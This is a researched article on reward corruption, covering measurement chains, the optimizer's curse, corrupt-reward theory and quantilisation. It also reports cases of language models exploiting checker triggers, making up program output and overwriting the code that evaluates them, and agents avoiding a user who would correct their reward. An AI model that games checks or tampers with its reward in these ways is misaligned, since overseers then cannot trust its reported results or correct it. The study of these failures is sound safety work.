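# AI agents whose rewards depend on measurements they do not control

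## How a reward is measured, and where the measurement can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time. The reward measures how good the chosen action was but not how good the alternatives would have been, so the agent has to try different actions and repeat the ones that lead to high rewards. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, set bids in advertising auctions and improve language models.

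In a working system, an instrument registers something that happened in the world, a network carries the reading, software turns the reading into an event such as "sale" or "successful pick", and a formula turns the event into a reward. These steps from the real quantity to the number are the measurement chain, which textbook problems leave out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) names the two ends of the chain. The true reward is how well the agent did by the standard its designers intended, and the observed reward is the number the agent receives. Reward corruption is any difference between the two, accidental or deliberate, and the paper models it as a function that turns true rewards into observed ones. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then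 gives the maximum reading even though the house is still dirty.

### One parcel and one sale

Amazon's Robin robots use suction cups to lift parcels from a jumbled pile on a conveyor belt and set them one at a time on small mobile robots, which carry them off for sorting. Amazon wants each attempt to put one undamaged parcel on one mobile robot. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how the fleet learned to do this. A camera looks straight down on each workcell, and Amazon's perception software divides the image into parcels. Each attempt is recorded as a success or a failure. The engineers used about 395,000 of these records, including 59,646 failures, to train a model to predict whether a proposed pick will succeed, and the robot tries the most promising pick first. This method predicts outcomes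 and then chooses a pick, so it is not full reinforcement learning, but it depends on the labels in the same way. If a certain kind of bad pick is recorded as a success, the robot will come to prefer that kind of pick.

Amazon runs every link of this chain, which makes a wrong label comparatively easy to trace, but the final score covers only part of what the company wants. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an improved system on two million picks, in which a perception system detected each parcel that failed to reach its mobile robot. These missed picks fell from 2.23 to 1.80 percent. Picks that lifted several parcels at once, which the prediction model was not trained to avoid, rose from 0.84 to 0.89 percent. The researchers suspect that a better grip lifts more parcels. The trade was clearly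 good for Amazon, and no instrument malfunctioned. The gap between the score and what Amazon wants came from the last link, the choice of which outcomes to count.

Measuring a sale involves more steps, controlled by more parties. Suppose an advertising network runs an agent that bids for ad space on phones, and the agent earns a reward when a person who tapped an ad later buys something in the advertised app. Apple's *AdAttributionKit* documentation describes one way an iPhone can report that purchase. The network signs the ad and sends it to a publisher's app, which displays it. The person taps the ad, installs the advertised app and opens it. The app developer's code then sets a "conversion value", whose meaning the developer has chosen. One value might stand for finishing a tutorial and another for a purchase. Apple decides how much detail the report may contain, and the phone sends the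 report. According to Apple's *Measuring ad performance with AdAttributionKit*, a report can arrive 24 to 48 hours after the person launches the app. The network checks the signature, matches the report to a campaign and computes the reward.

The publisher, the developer, Apple and the phone's owner all affect this number, and none of them runs the agent. If the developer's code contains a mistake, the bidding agent treats the resulting error as information about the ad. The older arrangement had fewer steps. *Challenges and approaches to privacy preserving post-click conversion prediction* (2022) describes how both apps reported to a tracking service under the phone's unique identifier, until a version of Apple's operating system released in April 2021 required apps to ask for the user's consent before reading the identifier.

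Designers can shorten the chain by rewarding something they can measure more directly. At Pinterest, Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest*, deployed an agent that once a day picks one of nine settings of the bidding controller for each advertising campaign. Its rewards depend on how much of the budget the campaign spends and on the cost per click, each compared with the existing system. Neither requires a report from a shop. But a click is further from what most advertisers want. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Meta's ad-writing model on click rates. They call these a proxy for the true goal, purchases per view, which is a much noisier measure because purchases are so sparse. So designers can deliberately accept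 some reward corruption, because an agent may learn better from a reliable measurement of a proxy than from a noisy measurement of the true goal.

### Control and influence

An agent can influence a measurement without controlling the instrument that makes it. It controls the instrument if it can alter the device, the program behind it or the stored reading. It influences the instrument if its actions affect the reading at all, and an agent whose actions had no effect on its readings could learn nothing from them. The bidding agent cannot open anybody's phone, and Robin's software does not write its own success labels, but that does not make either measurement safe from the agent. The robot in the shower has no access to its sensor's wiring, but it can still influence the reading by standing in the right place.

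Some robots carry the cameras used to score them. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses an automatic detector that gives a reward of 1 when it classifies the robot's own camera images as showing success. In a task that involves passing an object, success means that the gripper is closed and the object stays in the wrist camera's view for five frames in a row. The robot cannot change this rule, but it moves both the gripper and the camera, so it could earn the reward by closing the gripper beside the object while keeping the object in view. Whether a policy learns to do this depends on how often such a near miss satisfies the rule and how much easier it is than a real grasp. *CriticHack* (2026) offers evidence that training can lead policies to exploit faults of this sort. It found that robot policies trained on a visual model's scores handled the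 wrong object more often, although they had no control over the model.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide influence further into two kinds that need different repairs. An agent may change the relation between the task and the reading, for example by putting a picture in front of the camera. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. An agent may also leave that relation alone and seek out situations where the score was already too high. In the standard example, which is real, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and collected a high score while losing every race. Better shielding of the instrument might prevent the car's failure, but it would not prevent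 the boat's, where the designers had to change what the score counted.

Neither case requires the agent to understand its sensor or to intend a deception. Training strengthens whatever preceded a high number.

### Four kinds of failure

A measurement can be wrong even when nobody interferes and all the data arrive, because the instrument or the software makes an error. The errors that matter most in what follows are false positives, which are failures scored as successes, and they can be common. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 simulated robot episodes on each of two tasks, all flagged as successes. The flag was false in 238 episodes of a transfer task and 159 of an insertion task. The simulation deliberately varied the objects' positions and friction, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such flags would be false in a warehouse.

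Data can also arrive late or never. On the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, *LDACP* (2024) reports, half of the conversions in one type of app campaign came more than 46 minutes after the ad appeared, and a tenth came after about 46 hours or more. The bidding system adjusts roughly every 10 minutes. If it counts only the conversions reported so far, a good campaign looks like a bad one and the system bids too little for it. Data that never arrives causes a different problem, because it is rarely missing evenly across groups. Google's *About modeled online conversions* warns of "biased learning" when purchases by certain groups, such as people who refused consent, go unobserved. Automated bidding may then give those groups lower priority because they seem to buy less. Missing data can also send credit to the wrong ad network. In an example from Apple's *Using AdAttributionKit to measure app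 ad performance*, a person taps ads from networks A, B and C in that order and then downloads the app. If C has not registered with Apple's system, B gets the credit.

Outsiders may manipulate the measurement because they profit from what the agent does next. A dishonest advertising business might invent sales or send a genuine report twice. Apple signs its reports cryptographically to guard against this, and gives each a transaction number so that a network can recognise a repeat. The signature protects the report in transit and ties it to a conversion that Apple registered. No signature can show whether the person who installed the app had any interest in it, because that depends on an earlier step in the measurement.

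The remaining kind of failure is the agent's own influence on the measurement, which often begins as one of the other kinds. For example, glare might make a camera wrongly record a success on one pick in a thousand. This is an ordinary error as long as the robot encounters the glare by chance. Once the robot can learn to cause the glare, it can exploit the error, and past records no longer show how often the error will occur.

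Some automated systems act on a measurement without learning from it. For example, a lending contract on a blockchain may hold a borrower's collateral and sell it when its price falls below a set level. The contract gets the price from a feed called an oracle. Errors, delays and outside manipulation threaten such a contract as much as they threaten a learning agent, perhaps more, since its response is fixed and public. Its own sales may even move the price it uses. But the contract shares only part of a learning agent's problem, because it cannot learn to seek out faulty readings. Only people who could profit from such readings would search for them.

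### Why optimisation seeks out errors

Suppose an agent has three options with true values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The instrument measures the first two correctly but gives 0.9 for the third. An agent that always picks the highest reading takes the third option, so it observes a reward of 0.9 but achieves a true value of 0.2. Choosing at random would achieve 0.5 on average. The table shows the results when the agent picks the highest reading for some share of its choices and picks at random for the rest.

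| Share of choices that follow the highest reading | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.20 |

As the agent optimises harder, its measured results improve while its actual results get worse. Readings that are too low do much less damage than readings that are too high, because an agent that picks the highest reading passes over most options that read too low and chooses the one that reads too high. If the instrument had read the third option correctly and the first as 0.0, the agent would have chosen the second and lost only 0.1.

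A longer list of options makes this worse. If each option has a 1 percent chance of a large false reading, the chance of at least one such reading is about 3 percent with three options and 63 percent with a hundred. In practice the decline usually starts later than in the table, because the high readings also include good options. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a result from language models. A program generates many answers and keeps the one to which a reward model, a trained model whose score serves as the reward, gives the highest score. As the number of answers grows, that score keeps rising, while a stricter score that stands in for true quality rises and then falls.

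An agent that picks the option with the highest reading will tend to overestimate that option's value, even if the instrument's errors average zero. Suppose 100 options have the same true value, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The highest reading will exceed the true value by about 2.51σ on average, because the option with the largest error has the highest reading. For *n* options, the average overstatement is σ times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten.

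Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It weakens as the options' true values get further apart, though more slowly than its best-known paper first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculated the case of three options. When the true values are one standard deviation of the noise apart, the chosen option's value is overstated by 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper gave 0.22), and the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the overstatement falls to 0.07 standard deviations and the analyst picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

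A related effect in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize's value tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* notes that in the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. The gap is consistent with the winner's curse but doesn't show how large the effect was, since bidders may also have had different information or costs.

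A learning system that keeps whatever measures well can, at every round, adopt a harmful change and record it as a gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a language-model system that proposes changes to itself, tests them and keeps those with a positive measured effect. If a change does harm of size *e*, and the test is unbiased with noise of standard deviation *e*, the test rejects the change about 84 percent of the time. In the other 16 percent, the measurement is too favourable by 1.53*e* on average, so the system adopts a real loss of *e* and records a gain of about half that size.

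Analysts can correct for unbiased noise fairly easily by measuring the winner again with fresh data and trusting the second reading. They can also shrink every estimate towards the average before comparing them, shrinking the noisiest ones most. Neither step is reliable when the error comes from the situation itself, as it does in the shower or the lagoon. A second reading of the third option, for example, gives 0.9 again. This is why Everitt and colleagues treat reward corruption as a harder problem than noise.

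## What an agent can learn when its reward may be wrong

In the 2017 paper that introduced the robot in the shower, Everitt and colleagues worked out how much an agent can still learn from a reward that is always wrong in the same places. If the designers know nothing about where the errors are, rewards alone cannot guide the agent reliably. Fairly modest knowledge about the errors helps a good deal, but only if the agent is built to use it.

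### A model of corrupt rewards

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function, C, and call the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process. Each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the agent receives

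observed reward in *s* = Cₛ(true reward in *s*).

The subscript in Cₛ allows the corruption to differ from state to state. In most of the house the robot's sensor works, and Cₛ returns the true reward. In the shower, Cₛ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The robot knows its state and the reward it observes, but never sees the true reward or the corruption function.

The paper measures performance by regret, the total true reward the best policy would have collected minus the total true reward the agent collects. If the best policy collects 0.9 per step and the agent collects 0.2, regret grows by 0.7 per step. Because the designers do not know which environment the agent will meet, the paper judges an agent by its largest regret across all the environments they cannot rule out.

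### The mirrored house

Suppose any true rewards and any corruption function are possible. In one house, cleaning is truly worth 0.9 and reads 0.9, while standing in the shower is worth 0 and reads 1. In a second, mirrored house, every true reward *r* is replaced with 1 − *r*. Its corruption function first undoes this reversal and then applies the first house's corruption function, so every reading is the same in both houses.

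| Activity | Observed reward in both houses | True reward in the original | True reward in the mirrored house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Standing in the shower | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A robot has the same experiences in both houses, so it behaves the same way in both. At each step, its true reward is *r* in the original house and 1 − *r* in the mirrored house, and these add up to 1. So if it collects a total of G over *t* steps in the original house, it collects *t* − G in the mirrored house.

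Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original house and *m* the least. The most that any policy could collect in the mirrored house is then *t* − *m*. The robot's regret is M − G in the original house and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − G) = G − *m* in the mirrored house. These two regrets add up to M − *m*, so at least one is half of M − *m* or more. M − *m* is the regret of the worst possible policy. Applying the argument to the environment where M − *m* is largest gives the theorem that, in the worst case, no agent's regret is less than half that of the worst possible agent.

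In this house, M is 0.9*t* and *m* is zero, so every robot has a regret of at least 0.45 a step in one house or the other. A robot that tosses a coin between cleaning and showering has a regret of exactly 0.45 a step in both, which is the best any robot can guarantee. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation. A robot that avoids the shower in case its reward is false, and bakes cakes instead, is no safer, because its readings fit equally well with a house where the cake reward is false and the shower reward is genuine.

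Rewards can still be useful in practice despite the theorem, which relies on corruption functions that engineers would usually dismiss, such as one that reverses nearly every reading. But engineers need grounds from outside the readings to dismiss these functions, such as tests of the sensor.

### What a limit on corruption buys

A natural assumption is that at most *q* states are corrupt, and perhaps that some others are certified as safe, such as those where the robot is back in the laboratory. This excludes the mirrored house, where almost every reading is wrong. Limiting the size of each error instead would not fit the shower, where the reading is as high as possible and the true reward can be zero.

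Limiting the number of corrupt states does little to help an ordinary agent. Everitt and colleagues make the agent's task easier by also assuming that it can reach every state and stay in any of them, and that high rewards are plentiful, with at least half the states having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth having 0.9 or more, and so on. Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states not certified as safe. With 1,000 such states, that is 0.999, almost the worst possible. Two corrupt states are enough to cause this. After exploring, the agent stays permanently in the one with the highest reading, which has nearly the lowest true reward. The other has the highest true reward but the lowest reading, so the agent does not stay there.

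More surprisingly, the same thing can happen to an agent that tries to maximise true reward and treats its readings only as evidence. The agent allows that a high reading may be false, but it cannot tell which high reading is false, and it eventually has to settle in one state. Whichever state it picks, there is an environment that fits everything it has observed and in which that state is nearly worthless.

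An agent can protect itself by choosing less predictably. In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent chooses at random among the options that look best instead of always taking the top one. In the simple version, it visits every state, lists those whose readings reach a threshold, picks one of them at random and stays there.

With 1,000 states, of which at most 5 are corrupt, the best threshold for the guarantee is 1 − √(5/1,000), or about 0.929. Because high rewards are plentiful, at least about 71 states reach it. In the worst case, 5 of these are corrupt and worth nothing. The agent then has about a 93 percent chance of picking a genuine state, which is worth at least 0.929. Its expected true reward is at least 0.929 × 0.929, or about 0.864, so its average regret is at most 0.136. In general, the bound is 1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))², where *n* is now the total number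 of states. A higher threshold would make the genuine choices better but leave fewer states to choose from, so the 5 corrupt states would make up a larger share.

If every reading were correct, a quantilising agent would do slightly worse than one that takes the highest reading. The guarantee also depends heavily on how many good states there are, as the paper's experiment shows. It used a grid of 25 squares, including one corrupt square with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. When the grid also had four goal squares worth 0.9 each, a standard learning agent observed an average reward of 0.924 but earned a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 observed about the same reward but earned a true reward of 0.765. With only one goal square, the quantilising agent's true reward fell to 0.049. Lowering its threshold to 0.2 raised that to 0.378.

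Randomness helps here because the errors are where a maximising agent ends up. If corrupt states were scattered without regard to the agent's choices, choosing at random would not help. Occasional random steps are not enough, because an agent that otherwise heads for the highest reading still spends most of its time at the corrupt state.

In practical tasks an agent can rarely stay in one good state, so it has to choose among whole policies. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to this case, but their version requires estimating every policy's value, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. They consider decoupled feedback more promising, where the agent gets information about one situation's reward while in another. A later section covers this approach.

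### Language models and automatic checkers

The corrupt reward model allows any pattern of errors. Language-model training is a narrower case in which researchers can count the errors and vary them deliberately. The language model writes several answers to a problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The checker may compare the final answer with a key, run the answer as a program against a set of tests, or use another language model to judge it. A common training method, group relative policy optimization, then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

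Suppose the checker accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers (its false-positive rate) and rejects a fraction *b* of correct ones (its false-negative rate), and that nothing else about an answer affects the verdict. A correct answer then earns 1 − *b* on average, and a wrong one earns *a*. Subtracting the group average removes whatever all the answers have in common, so only the difference between these two numbers can guide the training:

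J = 1 − *a* − *b*.

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones.

If a checker accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, J is 0.7. In a large group where half the answers are correct, the correct ones earn 0.9 on average and the wrong ones earn 0.2, so the group average is 0.55. Correct answers therefore score an average of 0.35 above the group average, and wrong ones 0.35 below it. With a perfect checker, both gaps would be 0.5. The errors shrink the gaps to 70 percent of that size, but correct answers still score higher on average.

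Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for *p*, the share of wrong answers that a model gives to a problem. In its simplest form it is

d*p*/d*t* = −η (J/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. As long as J is positive, the errors change only the speed of learning. At a given σ, a J of 0.5 halves the speed and doubles the time needed. The last factor also means that a model that never produces a correct answer to a problem learns nothing from it, however good the checker is.

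The equation was tested by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python programming problems and altering the verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 training steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
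| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the equation predicts. Rad and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether the model would eventually have reached 20.8 percent with the noisy checkers.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because of σ. On a problem that the model solves 12.8 percent of the time, J/σ is about 1.56 for the checker that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives. The first checker rewards so few answers that each reward is far above the group average. The second rewards most answers, so a correct answer's reward is only slightly above average. According to the equation, this order reverses once the model gets nearly everything right, so false positives do more harm than false negatives mainly early in training, at least when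 errors are random.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The calculation of J assumes that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. But many real checkers' mistakes depend on something else in the answer, such as its format or a stock phrase. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

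The review reports an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which training with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions raised a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 4.82 percent to 72.02 percent. Training with correct rewards raised it to 75.85 percent. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), the checker's only error was to accept any answer containing the word "python", yet accuracy after training was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when the checker made no errors.

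The two experiments used different models and tasks, but Egashira and colleagues also tried random errors in their own set-up, on decimal arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker accepted a random half of the wrong answers, the model still reached 82.2 percent.

When a wrong answer earns a reward by luck, the model can't learn to repeat that success, because similar wrong answers are no more likely to be rewarded than any others. But if a particular word gets wrong answers rewarded, the model can learn to use it. As the word spreads through the model's answers, the false-positive rate climbs towards 100 percent and J falls towards zero, so J measured before training may be a poor guide to the checker's later behaviour. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the correct one. By about step 50 nearly every answer earned a reward,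 and learning stalled because rewards no longer differed within each group.

Only some triggers ruin a model. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound solutions and levelled off at 64.3 percent. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others and negative if they tend to be worse. They then trained 51 models, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

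| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrase "reason step by" came from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" appeared in equally poor answers but was rarer, and the model learned to answer correctly without it. Phrases that appeared in good answers became more common, whether or not they were common at first, and kept the model's performance middling.

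Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a failure than for preventing one. To calculate it, a designer needs a perfect checker and must already know the trigger, and a designer who had both could repair the fault.

A checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much it will harm training. In a variant of the experiment with nearly correct answers, the checker accepted errors on only one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers that could earn a reward, yet the results were worse, probably because the model learned to aim too high or too low. Another checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false-negative rate began near 100 percent, but this only slowed training. One model switched to Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

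### A trigger that pays half the time

Egashira and colleagues also tried making the "python" trigger less reliable. When it worked 80 percent of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. One model got worse at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost normal.

Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. That cannot be quite right, because conditional advantage is calculated from a perfect checker's verdicts and so does not depend on how often the trigger works. A more likely explanation is the difference in average reward between honest answers and made-up answers with the trigger. With a sound checker, honest arithmetic earned about 0.2 per answer at the start and 0.9 by the end. A made-up answer with the trigger earns about 1 if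 the trigger always works, which honest work never beats. If the trigger works half the time, the made-up answer earns about 0.5 on average, and honest work overtakes it once the model gets more than half its sums right. From then on, answers with the trigger score below the group average, and training suppresses them.

The temporary collapse at 80 percent fits this account, since honest work would take longer to overtake a reward of 0.8. But the experiment did not test the cause, and the model may also have had time to improve because the trigger was rare at first. If the account is right, an unreliable trigger would be more dangerous on harder tasks, where a model may never get half its answers right.

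Occasionally using a perfect checker also helped. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Checkers that nobody had sabotaged produce similar failures. In one case collected by Gupta and Joshi, a language-model judge accepted a stock opening phrase as an answer, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became that phrase. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In contrast, weak tests in a set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. Those errors were also systematic, but they were specific to particular problems, and a model has no control over which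 problem it receives.

### Where J mispredicts

J predicts learning imperfectly even when errors are random. Reversing the rewards on 30 percent of questions gives an overall J of 0.4, which should only slow learning. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated more reversals than that, as the 72.02 percent result shows, but Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed.

J can also underestimate how much a model will improve. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, for which J is zero, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

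Researchers disagree about why the scores rose. One suggestion is that clipping, a limit on how far each update can move the model, amplifies the model's existing habits, including reasoning in code, which is useful. Another is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from memory, against 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A third group argues that clipping has too small an effect to explain the rise and credits the model's general strength instead. Whichever explanation is right, a rise in test scores does not prove that the rewards carried any information. The reassuring 72.02 percent also deserves some caution, because it comes from a closely related model on the same test.

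The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Most published error rates for checkers were measured on fixed sets of answers, but the answers to be checked keep changing as a model trains. In one study outside reinforcement learning, a checker caught 68 percent of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent of those from strong ones. Adding judges may help less than expected, since they often make the same mistakes.

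### Agents that can change their own reading

In all these experiments, the model could choose what to submit but could not change the checker. Some agents can alter the process that produces their reward, which Everitt and colleagues (2021) call reward tampering. They distinguish two forms. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that trains that program, for example by rewriting a scoring rule. In reward-input tampering, the agent changes only the information that the program receives about the world, for example by covering a camera.

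A small grid world illustrates function tampering. The designers want an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave the rocks alone. Two settings determine whether rocks and diamonds add to or subtract from the agent's reward, and the agent can reach and change both. At the start, the settings wrongly reward rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them. An ordinary agent that plans well will set both to positive and collect both rocks and diamonds.

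One remedy is to make the agent judge its future by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. But if the agent takes into account that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current function, including its mistakes, so it avoids the user. If it instead plans as though the current function will govern all its later choices, it neither avoids the user nor changes the settings. However, it may then put itself in a position where it cannot achieve the next goal the user gives it.

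Another remedy is for the agent to treat the user's behaviour as evidence about the reward the designers intended. In the grid world, such an agent goes straight to the user to learn what that reward is. However, the designers must specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

These designs remove a reason to change the reward function, but they do not protect its input. An agent that leaves its scoring program alone can still gain reward by feeding the program a false picture of a clean house. The program will calculate the correct reward for that picture, even though the real house is not clean. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat input tampering as a separate problem with its own remedies.

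Tampering also occurs in language-model training. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. In one, the model tried to tamper, failed, and went back to honest work. It later succeeded, most readily when honest work was rarely rewarded. One small model ended up tampering in 99.9 percent of its attempts at the tasks and solving 1.2 percent of the tasks. But in another study, only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone.

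Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested input tampering in a grid world where an agent has to pick up a key and open a door. Success is rare at first, so the agent received a second reward for generally useful events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door. Each kind of event had a "need" level that fell when the event occurred, and the agent earned a reward according to how far the needs fell. Metoyer used an automatic search to try 240 versions of this reward and selected one that worked well. Agents with this reward had an average success rate of 0.829 over all of training, and all 20 training runs ended with the task solved.

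Metoyer then trained new agents with the same reward and one extra action, which set every need to zero without penalty and so gave the agent all of the second reward available at that moment. The average success rate fell to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 runs solved the task. In separate runs, agents with no second reward had averaged 0.286. Metoyer classes the extra action as input tampering because it changed the need levels used to calculate the reward, not the formula itself.

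In the last tenth of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9 percent of steps, less than the 14.3 percent that random choice among seven actions would produce, so they were not simply pressing it over and over. The reset raised their second reward only slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode. The more serious problem was probably that the agents lost guidance, because once a reset has given them the reward for picking up a key, actually picking it up adds almost nothing.

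An earlier experiment by Metoyer suggests that removing the incentive to tamper may not be enough. Agents with a similar hand-designed reward learned to press a reset and stopped solving the task, even though solving it was still the best policy under that reward. An analysis of incentives applies to an agent that finds the best policy, but a learning agent may settle for one that is easier to find. The 2026 result comes from one reward and one small task, with a reset that carried no penalty, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures would occur elsewhere. The search could not reject rewards vulnerable to the reset, because that action did not exist during the search. Metoyer recommends including likely exploits in the environments where designers select a reward, but this protects only against exploits that somebody has thought of.

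## Robots scored by cameras and sensors

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a simulated robot can get an exact reward from a one-line rule such as "the drawer is at least 54 millimetres open". A physical robot's motors report the angles of its joints, but nothing inside the robot detects whether a drawer opened or a memory module sits properly in its socket. Somebody has to build a way to measure these outcomes, and Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboReward* that the shortage of accurate reward measurements has severely limited reinforcement learning on real robots.

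### Ways to supply a reward

The most direct way to score a robot is with a dedicated sensor that detects success, such as a switch that closes when a part is fully seated. Such a sensor has few ways to go wrong, but each new task needs new hardware and a new scoring rule. A person can also watch and label every attempt, which works for a few hundred attempts but becomes expensive for the thousands that training often needs.

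A success classifier is a small image-recognition model that replaces the person who scores the robot. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained one for each of four assembly tasks, including the insertion of a memory module. An operator steered the robot through short trial runs and held down a button whenever the part was properly in place. For each task, this produced about 1,500 images labeled as successes, recorded while the button was down, and about 3,000 labeled as failures. During training, the robot received a reward of 1 when the classifier put the probability of success above 0.85, and 0 otherwise. An operator also stepped in to correct the robot's mistakes. The final policies succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of trials.

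A general visual reward model scores a video of an attempt against a written instruction, so one model can serve many tasks. Most start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet. Lee and colleagues trained theirs, also called RoboReward, to grade progress from 1 to 5. They chose grades because, in a simulation experiment, policies learned nearly as well from a model's progress scores as from exact rewards, but much worse from its yes-or-no scores.

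Without extra training, a vision-language model can be a very poor judge of a robot's success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only such a model's scores. The scores rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task, because the model kept reporting success too early. A stricter threshold removes some of these false positives. *VLAW* (2026) found that asking its model for a plain yes or no produced too many false positives, so it counted a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

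Good classifiers can also overestimate success. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, tested theirs on 500 simulated attempts. It passed 24 of 224 failures and rejected 8 of 276 successes, which gave an estimated success rate of 58.4 percent when the true rate was 55.2 percent. J, as defined in the previous section, is about 0.86. Random errors at that rate would slow learning only a little, but a camera's errors depend on where objects are, which the robot can change.

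### Blocked views and shifted instruments

When a gripper closes on an object, its fingers may hide the point of contact from the camera, so a reward given at that moment is partly a guess. Only the lift that follows shows whether the grip held. Extra training on images does not solve this, because a camera cannot detect contact force or how firm a grip is until something visibly slips.

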